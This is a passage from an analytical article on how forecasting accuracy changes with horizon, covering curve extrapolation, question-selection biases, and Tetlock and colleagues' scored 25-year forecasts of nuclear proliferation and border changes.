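Errors of this size also change the forecast from each curve. Suppose the group's true skill at four months was 0.52 instead of 0.60, a difference of 0.04 in AUC. The straight line would then reach zero after almost eighteen years instead of four, and the exponential would give a skill of 0.29 at ten years instead of 0.04. The superforecasters' real curve was about level between 125 and 375 days. If it were exactly level, all three methods would predict that accuracy never declines further, which is hard to believe.

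The choice of curve has mattered just as much with real data. niplav fitted two curves to forecasts from the hobbyist websites PredictionBook and Metaculus, and calculated when each curve reached a Brier score of 0.24, which is close to the score from always saying 50%.

| Data | Logistic curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| PredictionBook | 18 years | less than a day |
| Metaculus, public data | 3.6 years | about 75 days |
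| Metaculus, full data | about 638 days | about 111 days |

The exponential curve gave such short times partly because niplav required it to start with no error at a horizon of zero. The real forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.16 or 0.17, so the curve had to rise steeply to approach that level. The S-shaped logistic curve could start at a score of 0.125.

The logistic curve fitted slightly better in every case. On the full Metaculus data (about 229,000 forecasts), the average squared gap between the curve and the individual scores was 0.050 for the logistic and 0.053 for the exponential. niplav preferred the logistic mainly because we already know that forecasts more than 100 days ahead aren't close to random, and warned readers not to put much trust in any of the numbers. Other shapes are possible, and a later projection that runs to 100 years uses a log-logistic curve.

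The multi-year forecasts on the two websites don't extend the Good Judgment Project's curve. In an analysis for Rethink Priorities, Dillon found that only 1,369 of about 47,500 PredictionBook forecasts had horizons of more than five years. Their average Brier score was 0.140, better than the 0.162 for horizons of less than a year, so a curve fitted to these averages would imply that accuracy improves as the horizon lengthens. Dillon thinks a likely reason is that the long-range questions were easier. On Metaculus the average score worsened slightly, from 0.151 for horizons under a year to about 0.17 for longer ones. Users of both sites also chose which questions to answer, and on PredictionBook any user could decide how a question had turned out.

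Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment project has more useful data on horizons of up to five years. Muehlhauser reports that the experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes at horizons of one or two years, and about 13% at longer horizons, which were mostly three to five years. The decline is small, but many different curves would fit two averages over such broad ranges.

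### When the question gets easier

Even a precise curve might not measure the effect of forecasting further ahead. Many tournament questions are about whether something will happen by a certain date, and these questions change as the date approaches because there is less time left for it to happen.

Suppose a government has a 5% chance of falling in any month, and a question asks whether it will fall within twelve months. The probability is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. If the government is still in power eleven months later, the probability that it will fall before the deadline is only 5%. A forecaster who knows only the monthly risk will say 46% at first and 5% with one month left. The expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.05.

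This forecaster's score improves because the period left to forecast shrinks from a year to a month. The forecaster has learned nothing about why governments fall, and knows as much about the twelfth month as about the first.

Extending the curve would be especially misleading in this case, because the expected Brier score worsens between one month and twelve but is much better at ten years. The forecaster is most uncertain when the window is a little over thirteen months long, and becomes more confident as the window lengthens beyond that. Over ten years, the probability that the government falls at least once is 99.8%, and the expected Brier score is about 0.002.

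AUC avoids part of this problem because it depends only on how forecasters rank events. But a related problem arises when researchers count days backwards from the closing date, as in the Good Judgment Project's graph, if questions close as soon as the event happens. Suppose two governments each have a 5% monthly risk of falling, and the questions about them have the same twelve-month deadline. If the first government falls after six months and the second survives, the first question closes after six months and the second after twelve.

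One month before closing, the first question had seven months left before its deadline, so the forecaster gave it a 30% chance. The second had one month left, so it got 5%. The forecaster ranked the two governments correctly without any idea which would fall. The same would happen with every such pair, at every distance from closing, producing a perfect AUC of 1.

Real tournaments include questions with different risks and deadlines, which weakens this effect. The effect can't have been very strong at 375 days, when ordinary forecasters' AUC was close to 0.5. But it could have raised some parts of the curve more than others, and correcting for it would require each question's opening date, deadline and closing date.

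Researchers can avoid the problem in two ways. They can compare only forecasts made on the day a question opens, grouped by how long the question has to run. Or they can ask about a period of fixed length, such as whether a government will fall during March 2030, so that the window is one month long whether people forecast in 2027 or in February 2030.

### Which questions went into the curve

When Muehlhauser published the graph, a reader who had spent years trading in prediction markets objected that its slope depends on which questions the organisers asked. The curve would be high and flat for questions like whether the Sun will still exist in ten years, which is almost certain, and low and flat for questions like how a coin tossed on that day will land, which nobody can predict. A curve for political events that were uncertain in the short term mainly shows how quickly information about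 those events reached the forecasters.

According to a superforecaster whom Kokotajlo interviewed, the Good Judgment Project's organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. That makes for a better contest, since everyone gets the very easy questions right, but it removes events that informed people could already predict with confidence when the questions opened. It therefore lowers the accuracy curve at its longest horizons. A ten-year tournament that chose its questions in the same way would make the full range of things people care about look harder to predict than it is.

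The mix of questions also changes along the curve. Only questions that stayed open for more than a year can contribute to the result at 375 days, while almost all can contribute at 10 days. Suppose half the questions are easy and run for 100 days, and the other half are hard and run for 400. Average accuracy will drop sharply beyond 100 days even if no question becomes harder to forecast. If the longer questions are the easy ones, as they may have been on PredictionBook, the same effect hides a real decline.

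The trader concluded that there is no general answer to how predictable the future is. Another reader replied that the trader was giving up too early, because people could sort questions into kinds and measure how predictable each kind is. Kokotajlo similarly notes that information about the weather loses its value within days, while information about the climate stays useful for decades. The superforecaster in Kokotajlo's interview guessed that it is fairly easy to predict continued falls in the price of computer hardware or solar panels, but very hard to predict the appearance of new technologies.

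Sorting questions this way would make a curve more useful, but people would first have to know which kind each question is. One proposal is to ask forecasters to predict how well they and others will do on a set of questions before anyone answers them. Researchers could test those predictions on questions that resolve within a year or two. If forecasters can tell which of these questions they will forecast poorly, their opinions about which ten-year questions are hopeless would deserve some weight.

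The superforecaster's distinction separates AI questions that people often discuss together. A forecast of the price of computing power in 2036 extends a measured trend, while a forecast of when AGI will arrive concerns a technology that has never existed. If the superforecaster is right, accuracy could decline slowly for price forecasts and quickly for AGI forecasts, and a curve from questions about elections and wars would be a poor guide to either.

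### A half-life for knowledge

In *[Link] “How feasible is long-range forecasting?” (Open Phil)*, an online discussion of Muehlhauser's study, John Maxwell suggested a more deliberate way to project accuracy. Researchers would ask people to make forecasts at several short horizons, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to long horizons. Maxwell suggested that they might be able to estimate a "half-life" for the knowledge behind a forecast, by analogy with radioactive decay. If the half-life is $h$, then

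$$S(t) = S(0) \times 2^{-t/h}.$$

This is another form of the exponential curve from the invented example, where skill fell from 0.6 to 0.5 in eight months. That decline implies a half-life of about 30 months. Ten years is almost four half-lives, so only about a fifteenth of the initial skill would remain.

The weakness of the idea is that some of what forecasters know goes out of date sooner than the rest. A forecaster might know that a prime minister is ill, that an election is due next year, and that the country has been a stable democracy for a century. The first fact may be useless within months, while the last may be useful for decades.

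A mixture of this kind also fits the two points from the invented example. Suppose about a third of the group's initial skill comes from knowledge with a half-life of six months, and the rest from knowledge with a half-life of twenty years. Skill is again 0.6 at four months and 0.5 at twelve, but at ten years it is 0.32, compared with 0.04 for a single half-life of 30 months. Loss of the short-lived knowledge causes most of the decline in the first year, and that knowledge is gone long before the tenth, so the speed of the early decline is weak evidence of how long the rest will last.

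Accuracy can even fall and then recover as the forecast horizon lengthens, a pattern that no half-life can describe. niplav gives the example of a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Once someone sets it swinging, its position soon becomes very hard to predict, but an hour later it will almost certainly be hanging straight down.

Researchers have used economic trials to estimate how fast noise grows with the horizon, but estimating half-lives for judgmental forecasts would take data that existing tournaments mostly lack. The tournaments' usual scores can't be used for this because, as Murmann and Beisemann point out, they average a forecaster's errors over all the days a question was open without accounting for when each forecast was made. Researchers would need the date of every forecast. They would also need to ask the same kind of question at several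 horizons at once, such as whether a given party will be in government one, two, three, five and ten years from now, so that differences between questions aren't confused with the effect of the horizon. They would then have to estimate a separate half-life for each kind of question.

Some of the questions would have to run for several years. In the invented example, the exponential and the power law are almost identical during the first year, but by the third they imply AUCs of about 0.64 and 0.71. With around 400 independent questions, the standard error would be about 0.03, just small enough to start telling the two apart. Questions about the same few years share sources of error, so a real study would need more than 400. Even good three-year data could not show whether knowledge lasts fifteen years or fifty.

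A half-life for discrimination also wouldn't measure calibration. Someone who replied to Maxwell in the same discussion thought that forecasters obviously discriminate less well at longer horizons, and that the harder question is whether their probabilities remain trustworthy. The commenter's impression was that calibration doesn't get dramatically worse, and that forecasters could adjust if they learned that theirs did.

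Dillon's results give some reason for concern about a bias that an AUC curve would not show. On both PredictionBook and Metaculus, events happened less often than forecasters expected, and the bias seemed to grow with the horizon. Dillon used half the PredictionBook data from regular users to estimate how much to correct their forecasts. The correction turned a 60% forecast into about 55% for horizons under a year and about 41% for those over five years. Dillon advises against relying on the exact figures, because the corrected long-range forecasts still weren't well calibrated when tested on the other half of the data.

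Maxwell also suggested that researchers could avoid the wait by describing a historical situation to people who don't know what happened next and asking them to forecast it. Forecasters given a description of a country in 1890 could make a thirty-year forecast and have it scored in an afternoon. They would have to be ignorant of the period, though, and whoever wrote the descriptions would have to avoid choosing facts that seem important only because of what came later.

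## How did 25-year forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 turn out?

Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment project collected 25-year forecasts in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock and colleagues scored them in their 2023 study, after the last ones resolved in 2022. These forecasts are much easier to judge than most of the old ones Muehlhauser looked at, because the forecasters gave explicit probabilities and answered the same questions.

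The researchers asked for 25-year forecasts only when they had the chance, because few people expected anyone to show skill that far ahead. The study's acknowledged weaknesses include small samples, a crude measure of expertise, a flawed probability scale and rushed answers.

### What the forecasters had to predict

Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In each year they considered 21 candidates for nuclear weapons, nearly all of them countries, and estimated the probability that each would officially declare itself nuclear-armed within 5, 10 and 25 years. A declaration counted only if at least one verifiable test explosion supported it. India had tested a device in 1974 and Israel had an undeclared arsenal, so the forecasts for those two were about whether they would change their policy and declare openly.

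The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about borders. Some were about whether part of a country would break away, and others were about whether the border between two countries would move through war or negotiation.

Four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 counted as proliferation specialists because they said a good part of their career had involved nuclear weapons or their spread. In 1997, 11 of the 34 were proliferation specialists and 9 were border specialists, with some overlap. The rest were well-educated generalists, so the study compares specialists with informed outsiders rather than with the general public.

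The researchers chose these subjects to give long-range forecasters a fair chance. They wanted questions in what they call the "Goldilocks zone", neither hopeless, like naming the US president 25 years ahead, nor trivial, like judging whether Pakistan or Ireland was more likely to build a nuclear bomb. They looked for things that change slowly, with 5% to 25% of cases changing over 25 years, and left out countries such as Iceland and Fiji.

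Forecasters answered on an 11-point scale from 0 to 100% in steps of 10%. The researchers told them to answer zero if a probability seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero, which could mean anything from "impossible" to "just under 5%". Forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

### How the forecasts scored

Three countries declared themselves nuclear powers. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Forecasters considered Pakistan and North Korea in both 1988 and 1997 but India only in 1988, so the three countries account for five "yes" outcomes among the 42 questions at 25 years. Only one "yes" came within five years of a forecast, when Pakistan tested its weapons a year after the 1997 survey.

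Border changes were more common, occurring in 9 of 40 questions over 25 years. They included the break-up of Sudan and changes between Russia and Ukraine, Serbia and Kosovo, and Armenia and Azerbaijan. The nine were not independent surprises, since three involved Ethiopia, two Russia and two Serbia.

The table shows average Brier scores. The base-rate rule assigns every country a probability equal to the event's actual frequency over that period, and the no-change rule always assigns 0%.

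| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear proliferation** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Base-rate rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| No-change rule | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Borders** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Base-rate rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| No-change rule | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

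At 10 and 25 years, specialists and non-specialists beat both rules on proliferation and on borders. Specialists did better than non-specialists on proliferation but not on borders.

The proliferation specialists' advantage came almost entirely from better discrimination. Both groups were well calibrated, with calibration errors of 0.002 and 0.003 averaged over the three horizons. The specialists also raised fewer false alarms. When they gave an event a probability above 50%, it did not happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

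*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues to three commentaries on the study, gives AUCs for the same forecasts. On proliferation, the specialists' AUC fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the others' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75, with little difference between the two groups. All of these are far above chance.

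The five-year proliferation figures are weaker evidence than they look, because only one country, Pakistan, went nuclear in that period. According to the reply, someone who acted whenever a specialist gave at least a 30% chance would have caught 82% of the countries that went nuclear within five years, with false alarms for only 4% of the rest. Eleven specialists made forecasts about Pakistan in 1997, so the 82% means that nine of them gave it at least a 30% chance.

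The reply also gives each group's average 25-year forecast, combining the two surveys.

| Candidate | Specialists | Others | Declared nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Germany | 6% | 5% | No |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |
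| South Korea | 5% | 10% | No |
| Egypt | 4% | 8% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |
| Twelve others, on average | 4% | 8% | No |

Both groups ranked the three countries that went nuclear above the eight other countries listed by name. But the non-specialists barely distinguished between North Korea (52%) and Iraq (49%), while the specialists gave them 72% and 37%. Averaging people's forecasts generally improved accuracy, and Tetlock and colleagues found that it helped most with 25-year forecasts.

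### Did skill fall with the horizon?

Raw scores can worsen at longer horizons even if forecasters are no less skilled, so the next table gives the percentage by which each group's Brier score beats the base-rate rule's.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists on proliferation | 0% | 67% | 50% |
| Others on proliferation | −50% | 33% | 20% |
| Both groups on borders | 33% | 36% | 12% |

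In every row, skill is higher at ten years than at five, and then falls.

The five-year proliferation figures are unreliable because the study reports scores to only two decimal places. The specialists' reported score of 0.02 could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, and the base-rate rule's exact score was about 0.023, so the specialists' skill at five years could be anywhere from −8% to 35%.

The baseline also doesn't match the mix of questions the forecasters answered. Pakistan's tests came within five years of the 1997 forecasts but not of the 1988 ones, and most of the forecasters took part in 1997. About 2.4% of the five-year questions resolved "yes", but those questions made up 3.8% of the specialists' forecasts. We can correct for this approximately, because the study reports the average and spread of each group's forecasts. After the correction, the specialists' skill is about 39%,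 65% and 49% at the three horizons, and the others' is about 9%, 39% and 18%. Skill still rises and then falls, but less sharply.

The peak at ten years may be partly luck. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons ten years after the 1988 survey, and North Korea did so nine years after the 1997 one. If all three countries had tested two years later, three of the four "yes" outcomes at ten years would have been "no".

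The base-rate rule also benefits from hindsight, because nobody in 1997 knew that 9 of the 40 borders would change. A forecaster using a base rate estimated at the time would probably have done worse than the rule, so the real forecasters deserve some credit for beating it.

But the rule is easy to beat in another way, because it gives Sweden the same probability as Pakistan. Giving 50% to every country with an active weapons programme or an undeclared capability, and zero to the rest, would have scored about 0.07 at 25 years, better than the non-specialists' 0.08 but worse than the specialists' 0.05. Going by the study's descriptions, the countries given 50% would have been Pakistan, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya in both years, plus India and Israel in 1988. The choice of 50% benefits from hindsight, since 5 of those 12 cases resolved "yes".

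Much of the apparent skill at 25 years could therefore have come from knowing which countries were trying to build a bomb. The specialists knew more than that, especially at ten years, when they scored 0.03 and the same rule would again have scored 0.07.

Forecasters also had to decide how much to raise their probabilities for longer periods. If the risk is constant, a 20% chance over five years implies a 36% chance over ten and a 67% chance over 25.

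Tetlock and colleagues used each person's five-year forecast to calculate what the longer ones should have been if the risk was constant over time. The actual forecasts differed from the calculated ones by an average of 8 percentage points. People whose five-year forecast was 10% or more usually raised their longer forecasts by less than the calculation implied. That would be a mistake only if the risk really was constant, and a forecaster might have had good reason to expect a country's incentives to build a bomb to weaken.

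The proliferation specialists' forecasts were closest to the calculated ones, so the study suggests that logical consistency helps explain their accuracy. This evidence is weak because the study found no statistically significant difference between specialists and others in how close their forecasts came.

### Projecting the scores to 100 years

Tetlock and colleagues also projected the Brier scores to horizons of 50 and 100 years. They used a log-logistic curve,

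$$BS(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/\alpha)^{-\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the horizon in years, $\alpha$ is the horizon at which the score reaches 0.5, and $\beta$ controls how quickly it gets worse. The score is zero at a horizon of zero, on the assumption that forecasters know the present state of the world.

The curve is easier to work with in the form

$$\frac{BS}{1-BS} = \left(\frac{t}{\alpha}\right)^{\beta}.$$

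Every time the horizon doubles, the left-hand side grows by the same factor, $2^\beta$, so we can draw a curve through two points and extend it by hand.

For proliferation specialists, the score was 0.02 at five years and 0.05 at 25. The left-hand side was 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204, and then 0.05/0.95, or about 0.0526. It grew by a factor of 2.58 while the horizon grew by a factor of five, so

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 2.58}{\ln 5} \approx 0.59.$$

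Doubling the horizon therefore multiplies the left-hand side by about 1.50. It is 0.079 at 50 years, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.07, and 0.119 at 100 years, which corresponds to about 0.11.

| | 25 years (actual) | 50 years | 100 years | Horizon at which the score reaches 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists on proliferation | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 | about 575 years |
| Others on proliferation | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.17 | about 200 years |
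| Both groups on borders | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.30 | about 68 years |

On borders, the study's own curves reach 0.25, the score from always saying 50%, "just after 50 years". They differ from the two-point curve partly because the study also used the ten-year forecasts. The two-point curve implies a score of 0.09 at ten years, but the actual score was 0.07. The best fit to all three rounded averages is steeper and reaches 0.25 at about 60 years. Rounding also matters because, depending on the exact scores behind 0.06 and 0.15, the two-point curve could reach 0.25 anywhere between about 58 and 85 years.

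A bigger problem is that the researchers assumed a curve on which every group's score eventually rises past 0.25, whatever the data. The formula approaches 1 as the horizon grows, and a forecaster can score 1 only by being completely certain and wrong every time. Someone who knew nothing about the distant future, and realised it, could say 50% every time and score 0.25 at any horizon. The crossing point therefore isn't evidence that knowledge of borders runs out after 50 or 70 years.

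Beating 0.25 is also a low standard for rare events. At 25 years, someone who gave every candidate country a 0% chance of declaring nuclear weapons would have scored 0.12. The projected score of 0.11 at 100 years is well below 0.25, but whether it shows any skill depends on how many countries declare nuclear weapons by then.

If no more candidates went nuclear, the base rate would stay at 12% and the base-rate rule would still score about 0.10. The specialists' projected skill would be about 30% at 50 years and zero at 100. If candidates instead kept going nuclear at the average rate of the first 25 years, the base rate would reach about 40% after 100 years and the rule would score 0.24. The specialists' skill would then be above 50% at both horizons. The same projected scores can therefore mean either that the specialists' knowledge disappears within a century or that it barely declines.

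Tetlock and colleagues themselves say that a strong case for long-range forecasting would need more than this kind of extrapolation. We can't tell from a formula's fit to the data whether the process behind the data will stay the same, as in the invented example with three curves. No one can check these projections directly either, because the only 50- and 100-year forecasts in the study are about nuclear war.

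### How much depends on a few events

The evidence for the specialists' advantage on proliferation is much weaker than 126 comparisons suggest. The usual statistical test compares the two groups' average scores on 126 items (42 questions at three horizons each), and by that test the advantage is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the items are far from independent. A country that goes nuclear within five years has also done so within 10 and 25, most of the countries appeared in both surveys, and every "yes" came from just three countries.

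Of the countries that did not become nuclear powers, Iran came closest. Specialists had given it a 52% chance of becoming one within 25 years, and other forecasters 46%. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had become a nuclear power between 2008 and 2022, the specialists' advantage grew slightly. When they also assumed that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed Iran, everyone's scores became much worse, and the specialists' advantage shrank but did not disappear. In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues say that a chain reaction in the Arab world and beyond would soon have eliminated that advantage.

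One forecaster in 1997 expected Israel and the United States to make it hard for Middle Eastern countries to build a nuclear bomb. The two countries bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran had still not let UN inspectors return to those sites, or inspect another enrichment plant at Isfahan, by mid-November 2026. These events came after the 25-year forecasts resolved, so they don't change anyone's score.

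A single nuclear attack could have turned a good forecasting record into a bad one. In 1997, proliferation specialists gave, on average, a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and an 11% chance within 25. The other forecasters gave 13% and 18%. No one used a nuclear weapon in combat, so the specialists scored better. If someone had done so before 2007, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

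We can't tell from one run of history whether the specialists judged the risk well or were lucky. At longer horizons the two groups hardly disagreed. Specialists gave 29% over 50 years and 40% over 100, while the others gave 30% and 42%, so trusting the specialists more would barely change which risk estimate to use for 2097.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts of catastrophes with a logarithmic rule instead of the Brier score. If a nuclear war happens, someone who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98 and someone who gave it 10% gets 0.81, which is not much better. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the two forecasters would get 4.6 and 2.3. This larger gap gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a small risk.

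The choice of questions also affects how impressive the results look. Suppose the researchers had doubled the number of borders that didn't change by adding ones like the border between Norway and Sweden, and everyone had rated these less likely to change than every border that did. The 25-year AUC for borders would have risen from 0.75 to 0.875 without anyone knowing more about the future. According to the reply, people who try to write questions of medium difficulty have to be forecasters themselves.

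The researchers acknowledge that they posed easy questions "in a placid period of history". But specialists did more than dismiss countries that any newspaper reader would have dismissed. They still beat the others when the researchers counted only the three countries that went nuclear, and also when the researchers added Iran and other countries that monitoring agencies were watching. The first test would reward anyone who gave high probabilities to everything, so it has to be read together with the specialists' lower rate of false alarms.

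*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) surveyed forecasts of nuclear proliferation that intelligence agencies and independent experts had made since the start of the Cold War, and found that they were persistently inaccurate, mostly because they were too pessimistic. In 1963, President Kennedy projected that 25 or more countries might get nuclear weapons, but by 2023 only nine had them. These failures don't necessarily contradict the study, because someone can expect far too many countries to build a bomb and still rank the candidates in the right order. But the failures make it risky to assume that proliferation experts will be well calibrated in other periods.

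### Why was proliferation easier to predict than borders?

The three commentators on the study were political scientists. One of them, Daniel Treisman, proposed that events are predictable when they have regular causes, so that similar conditions tend to produce similar results. According to Tetlock and colleagues, Treisman thinks that a country needs a fairly clear set of things to build a nuclear weapon, while borders change for many reasons that depend on local circumstances.

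Causal regularity could also explain when expertise helps. Experts should have the largest advantage when patterns exist but take specialised knowledge to recognise. They should have little advantage when causes are so regular that everyone can see what will happen, or so irregular that nobody can. Proliferation may have been between these extremes in 1988 and 1997.

On this view, a longer horizon need not make a forecast harder. In separate research, Treisman found that countries with higher incomes were more likely to become democratic over 10 to 20 years, but not necessarily over shorter periods. The proposed reason is that income matters only when something disrupts the existing government, such as an economic crisis, a military defeat or a change of leader. As with the earlier example of a government at constant risk of falling, a forecaster who couldn't predict when a disruption would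 come could still be fairly sure of one within twenty years.

It is hard to decide in advance which subjects are causally regular. If we call proliferation regular because people predicted it well, then using regularity to explain their success is circular. The explanation is useful only if someone can classify subjects before seeing the forecasters' scores. There are independent grounds for calling nuclear proliferation regular, because the engineering requirements are well understood, but a government's decision to build a bomb also depends on politics.

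Paul Poast of the University of Chicago gives a related explanation in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*. He says outsiders who follow the news about a nuclear programme will probably miss or misread important technical details, and so underestimate how hard it is to build a weapon. Border disputes take less technical knowledge to understand. His explanation fits the non-specialists' higher rate of false alarms, but it doesn't explain why they also gave lower probabilities to the three countries that did succeed.

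Etel Solingen suggested that the generalists went wrong by following neorealism, a popular theory of international politics. According to this theory, no one can guarantee a country's safety, and states eventually stop trusting their protectors. A country that has dangerous neighbours and can build nuclear weapons is therefore likely to build them. Generalists who thought this way would have overestimated the probability that countries such as Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Egypt would do so.

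Tetlock and colleagues think the country averages support this idea. They name eight countries that a neorealist would have worried about and that did not go nuclear, and the generalists gave higher probabilities than the specialists to six of them. But the generalists were also too high on the twelve other candidates, and their average was about 4 percentage points above the specialists' in both groups. A simpler explanation is that the generalists knew less about every country, and so gave probabilities that were too high for the unlikely cases and too low for the likely ones.

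Border specialists may have shown no advantage partly because of how the study defined them. It counted people as experts if they had written about secession, civil war or border disputes in general. But the questions ranged from Canada to Sudan to the border between China and India, and few people could know the politics of all of them. The results don't rule out that a specialist on Ethiopia would have forecast Ethiopia's borders better than an outsider.

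Tetlock and colleagues suggest testing some of these ideas in a new tournament running from 2024 to 2049. They would give some non-specialists a checklist of questions, such as whether a country has the technology to build a bomb and whether its leaders see more to gain than to lose. If proliferation has regular causes, the checklist should bring non-specialists closer to the experts in accuracy. A similar checklist should help less with forecasts about borders. Five-year results could show whether the checklists had any effect long before the tournament ends.

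Poast also questions whether yes-or-no forecasts are the right thing to study, arguing that good theories predict what will happen under particular conditions. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale conflict, assuming that the NATO alliance would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, and the major powers of western and central Europe stayed at peace with each other. Poast concludes that the forecast was quite accurate. It would be safer to call it untested, since nobody knows what would have happened if NATO had dissolved.

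Tetlock and colleagues agree that conditional forecasts would be more useful to governments, which want to know how sanctions or a military threat would change the chance of an Iranian bomb. But such forecasts are harder to score. If researchers asked for forecasts about Iran with and without tougher sanctions, they could check only one, because only one of those conditions can come true.

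## Must accuracy fall to chance in the long run?

People often claim that experts' forecasts become no better than chance about five years ahead, usually citing Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment project. Tetlock helped to spread the claim. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner wrote that, apart from lucky hits, nobody has shown an ability to predict politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", such as that there will be conflicts. They added that in Tetlock's research, experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out".

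### What the five-year data show

Muehlhauser compared this passage with the scores in Tetlock's 2005 book and found a smaller decline than he had expected from the claim. In the table, "non-experts" are people forecasting outside their own field.

| | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1–2 years | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Experts, mostly 3–5 years | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Non-experts, 1–2 years | 0.024 | 0.023 |
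| Non-experts, mostly 3–5 years | 0.020 | 0.021 |

The calibration error is the squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, so a score of 0.01 means a gap of about 10 percentage points. The experts' typical gap grew from about 15 points to 16, while the non-experts' shrank from about 15 to 14. Discrimination uses a different scale from the AUC. Higher is better, and zero means that forecasters can't tell which events will happen. Experts lost about a fifth of their discrimination and non-experts about a tenth, so both groups moved toward chance but stayed well above it.

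The table also has no separate figure for five years, because Tetlock grouped forecasts of three to five years with a few longer ones. It therefore can't show a collapse in accuracy at year five, and it provides almost no evidence about year ten.

The experts did lose their advantage over non-experts at the longer horizons, where both groups scored 0.021. As people repeated this result, "no better than an outsider" may have become "no better than chance."

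There is one sense in which the pessimists have a point. Tetlock and colleagues split the Brier score as follows:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} + \text{calibration error} - \text{discrimination}.$$

Uncertainty here is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the base rate, so a forecaster beats the base rate only if discrimination is larger than calibration error. If the 2005 scores combine in this way, the experts were 0.004 better than the base rate at one to two years and 0.005 worse at the longer horizons. At those horizons they could still tell likely events from unlikely ones, but they would have scored slightly better by always stating the base rate. Both margins are small, about 3% of the base-rate score.

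Tetlock and colleagues write in their 2023 study that the original project did not show that forecasting beyond three or five years is futile, and had no data that directly addressed the question. They also say that how quickly accuracy declined varied with the region, the period and the kind of outcome.

Philosophers have used Tetlock's results in debates about longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the very distant future. A version of *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* on the Effective Altruism Forum cites his 2005 book as evidence that experts sometimes do little better than chance. In a note to the journal version, Tarsney (2023) warns that Tetlock may have drawn too pessimistic a conclusion from data in which accuracy stays significantly above chance.

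Tarsney also cites the 2013 study of technology forecasts by Fye and colleagues, who concluded that long-term forecasts succeed less often than random guesses. That result depends on the comparison with guessing that Muehlhauser found unconvincing.

### Arguments that foresight must run out

Since the data stop so early, the case that accuracy eventually reaches chance rests mostly on general arguments about how the world works.

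The best-known argument that accuracy must fall to chance comes from chaos theory. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow into large ones. If human societies behave like this, Tarsney writes, we may never be able to measure the present well enough to influence the far future predictably. Suppose that any error in measuring the present doubles every year, and that a forecast becomes useless once the error is a thousand times its original size. The forecast is then good for about ten years. Measuring the present a thousand times more precisely would add only about ten more.

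David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt discuss the prospects for forecasting decades or centuries ahead in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). According to *Bridging Data and Humanity*, a reader's essay about the book, they count nonlinear dynamics and incomplete data among the obstacles. In chaotic systems these two obstacles compound each other, because the dynamics magnify the errors that missing data cause.

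But many systems correct small disturbances instead of magnifying them. Suppose unemployment in some country closes half the gap to its long-run average every year. If a recession raises unemployment by 4 percentage points, that effect will shrink to 2 points after one year and about 0.004 points after ten. Someone forecasting ten years ahead can ignore the recession and predict the average, allowing for shocks that haven't happened yet.

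Even if this reply is right, a forecaster who knows only the averages can say which of two countries will probably have more unemployment in the 2040s, but not which years will be bad. Such a forecaster predicts no better than the base rate would, although the base rate is still informative.

Skeptics can also reply that nobody knows in advance whether correcting forces will be strong enough to contain a shock. When a small bank fails, other banks may absorb the loss, or frightened customers may withdraw their money from those banks too. A long-run forecaster has to know whether a system dampens shocks or amplifies them, and whether that will change.

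Long chains of conditions raise a different problem, because a modest error about each step produces a large error about the outcome. Suppose an outcome requires ten steps, and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The chance that all ten happen is then about 11%. If the true figure for each step is 70%, the chance is about 3%, and if it is 90%, the chance is about 35%.

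The argument is much weaker when an outcome can come about in many ways. If there are a hundred independent routes to it, each with ten steps, the outcome is at least 94% likely whether the chance of each step is 70%, 80% or 90%. Real routes often share steps, so having many of them raises the probability by less than this. For example, a technology that dozens of companies could invent separately might still depend on a single supplier of chips.

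A long chain also doesn't imply ignorance. If a forecaster gives an 11% chance to each of many ten-step outcomes and 11% of them happen, the forecasts are calibrated. The chain only makes it hard to be confident that any particular outcome will happen.

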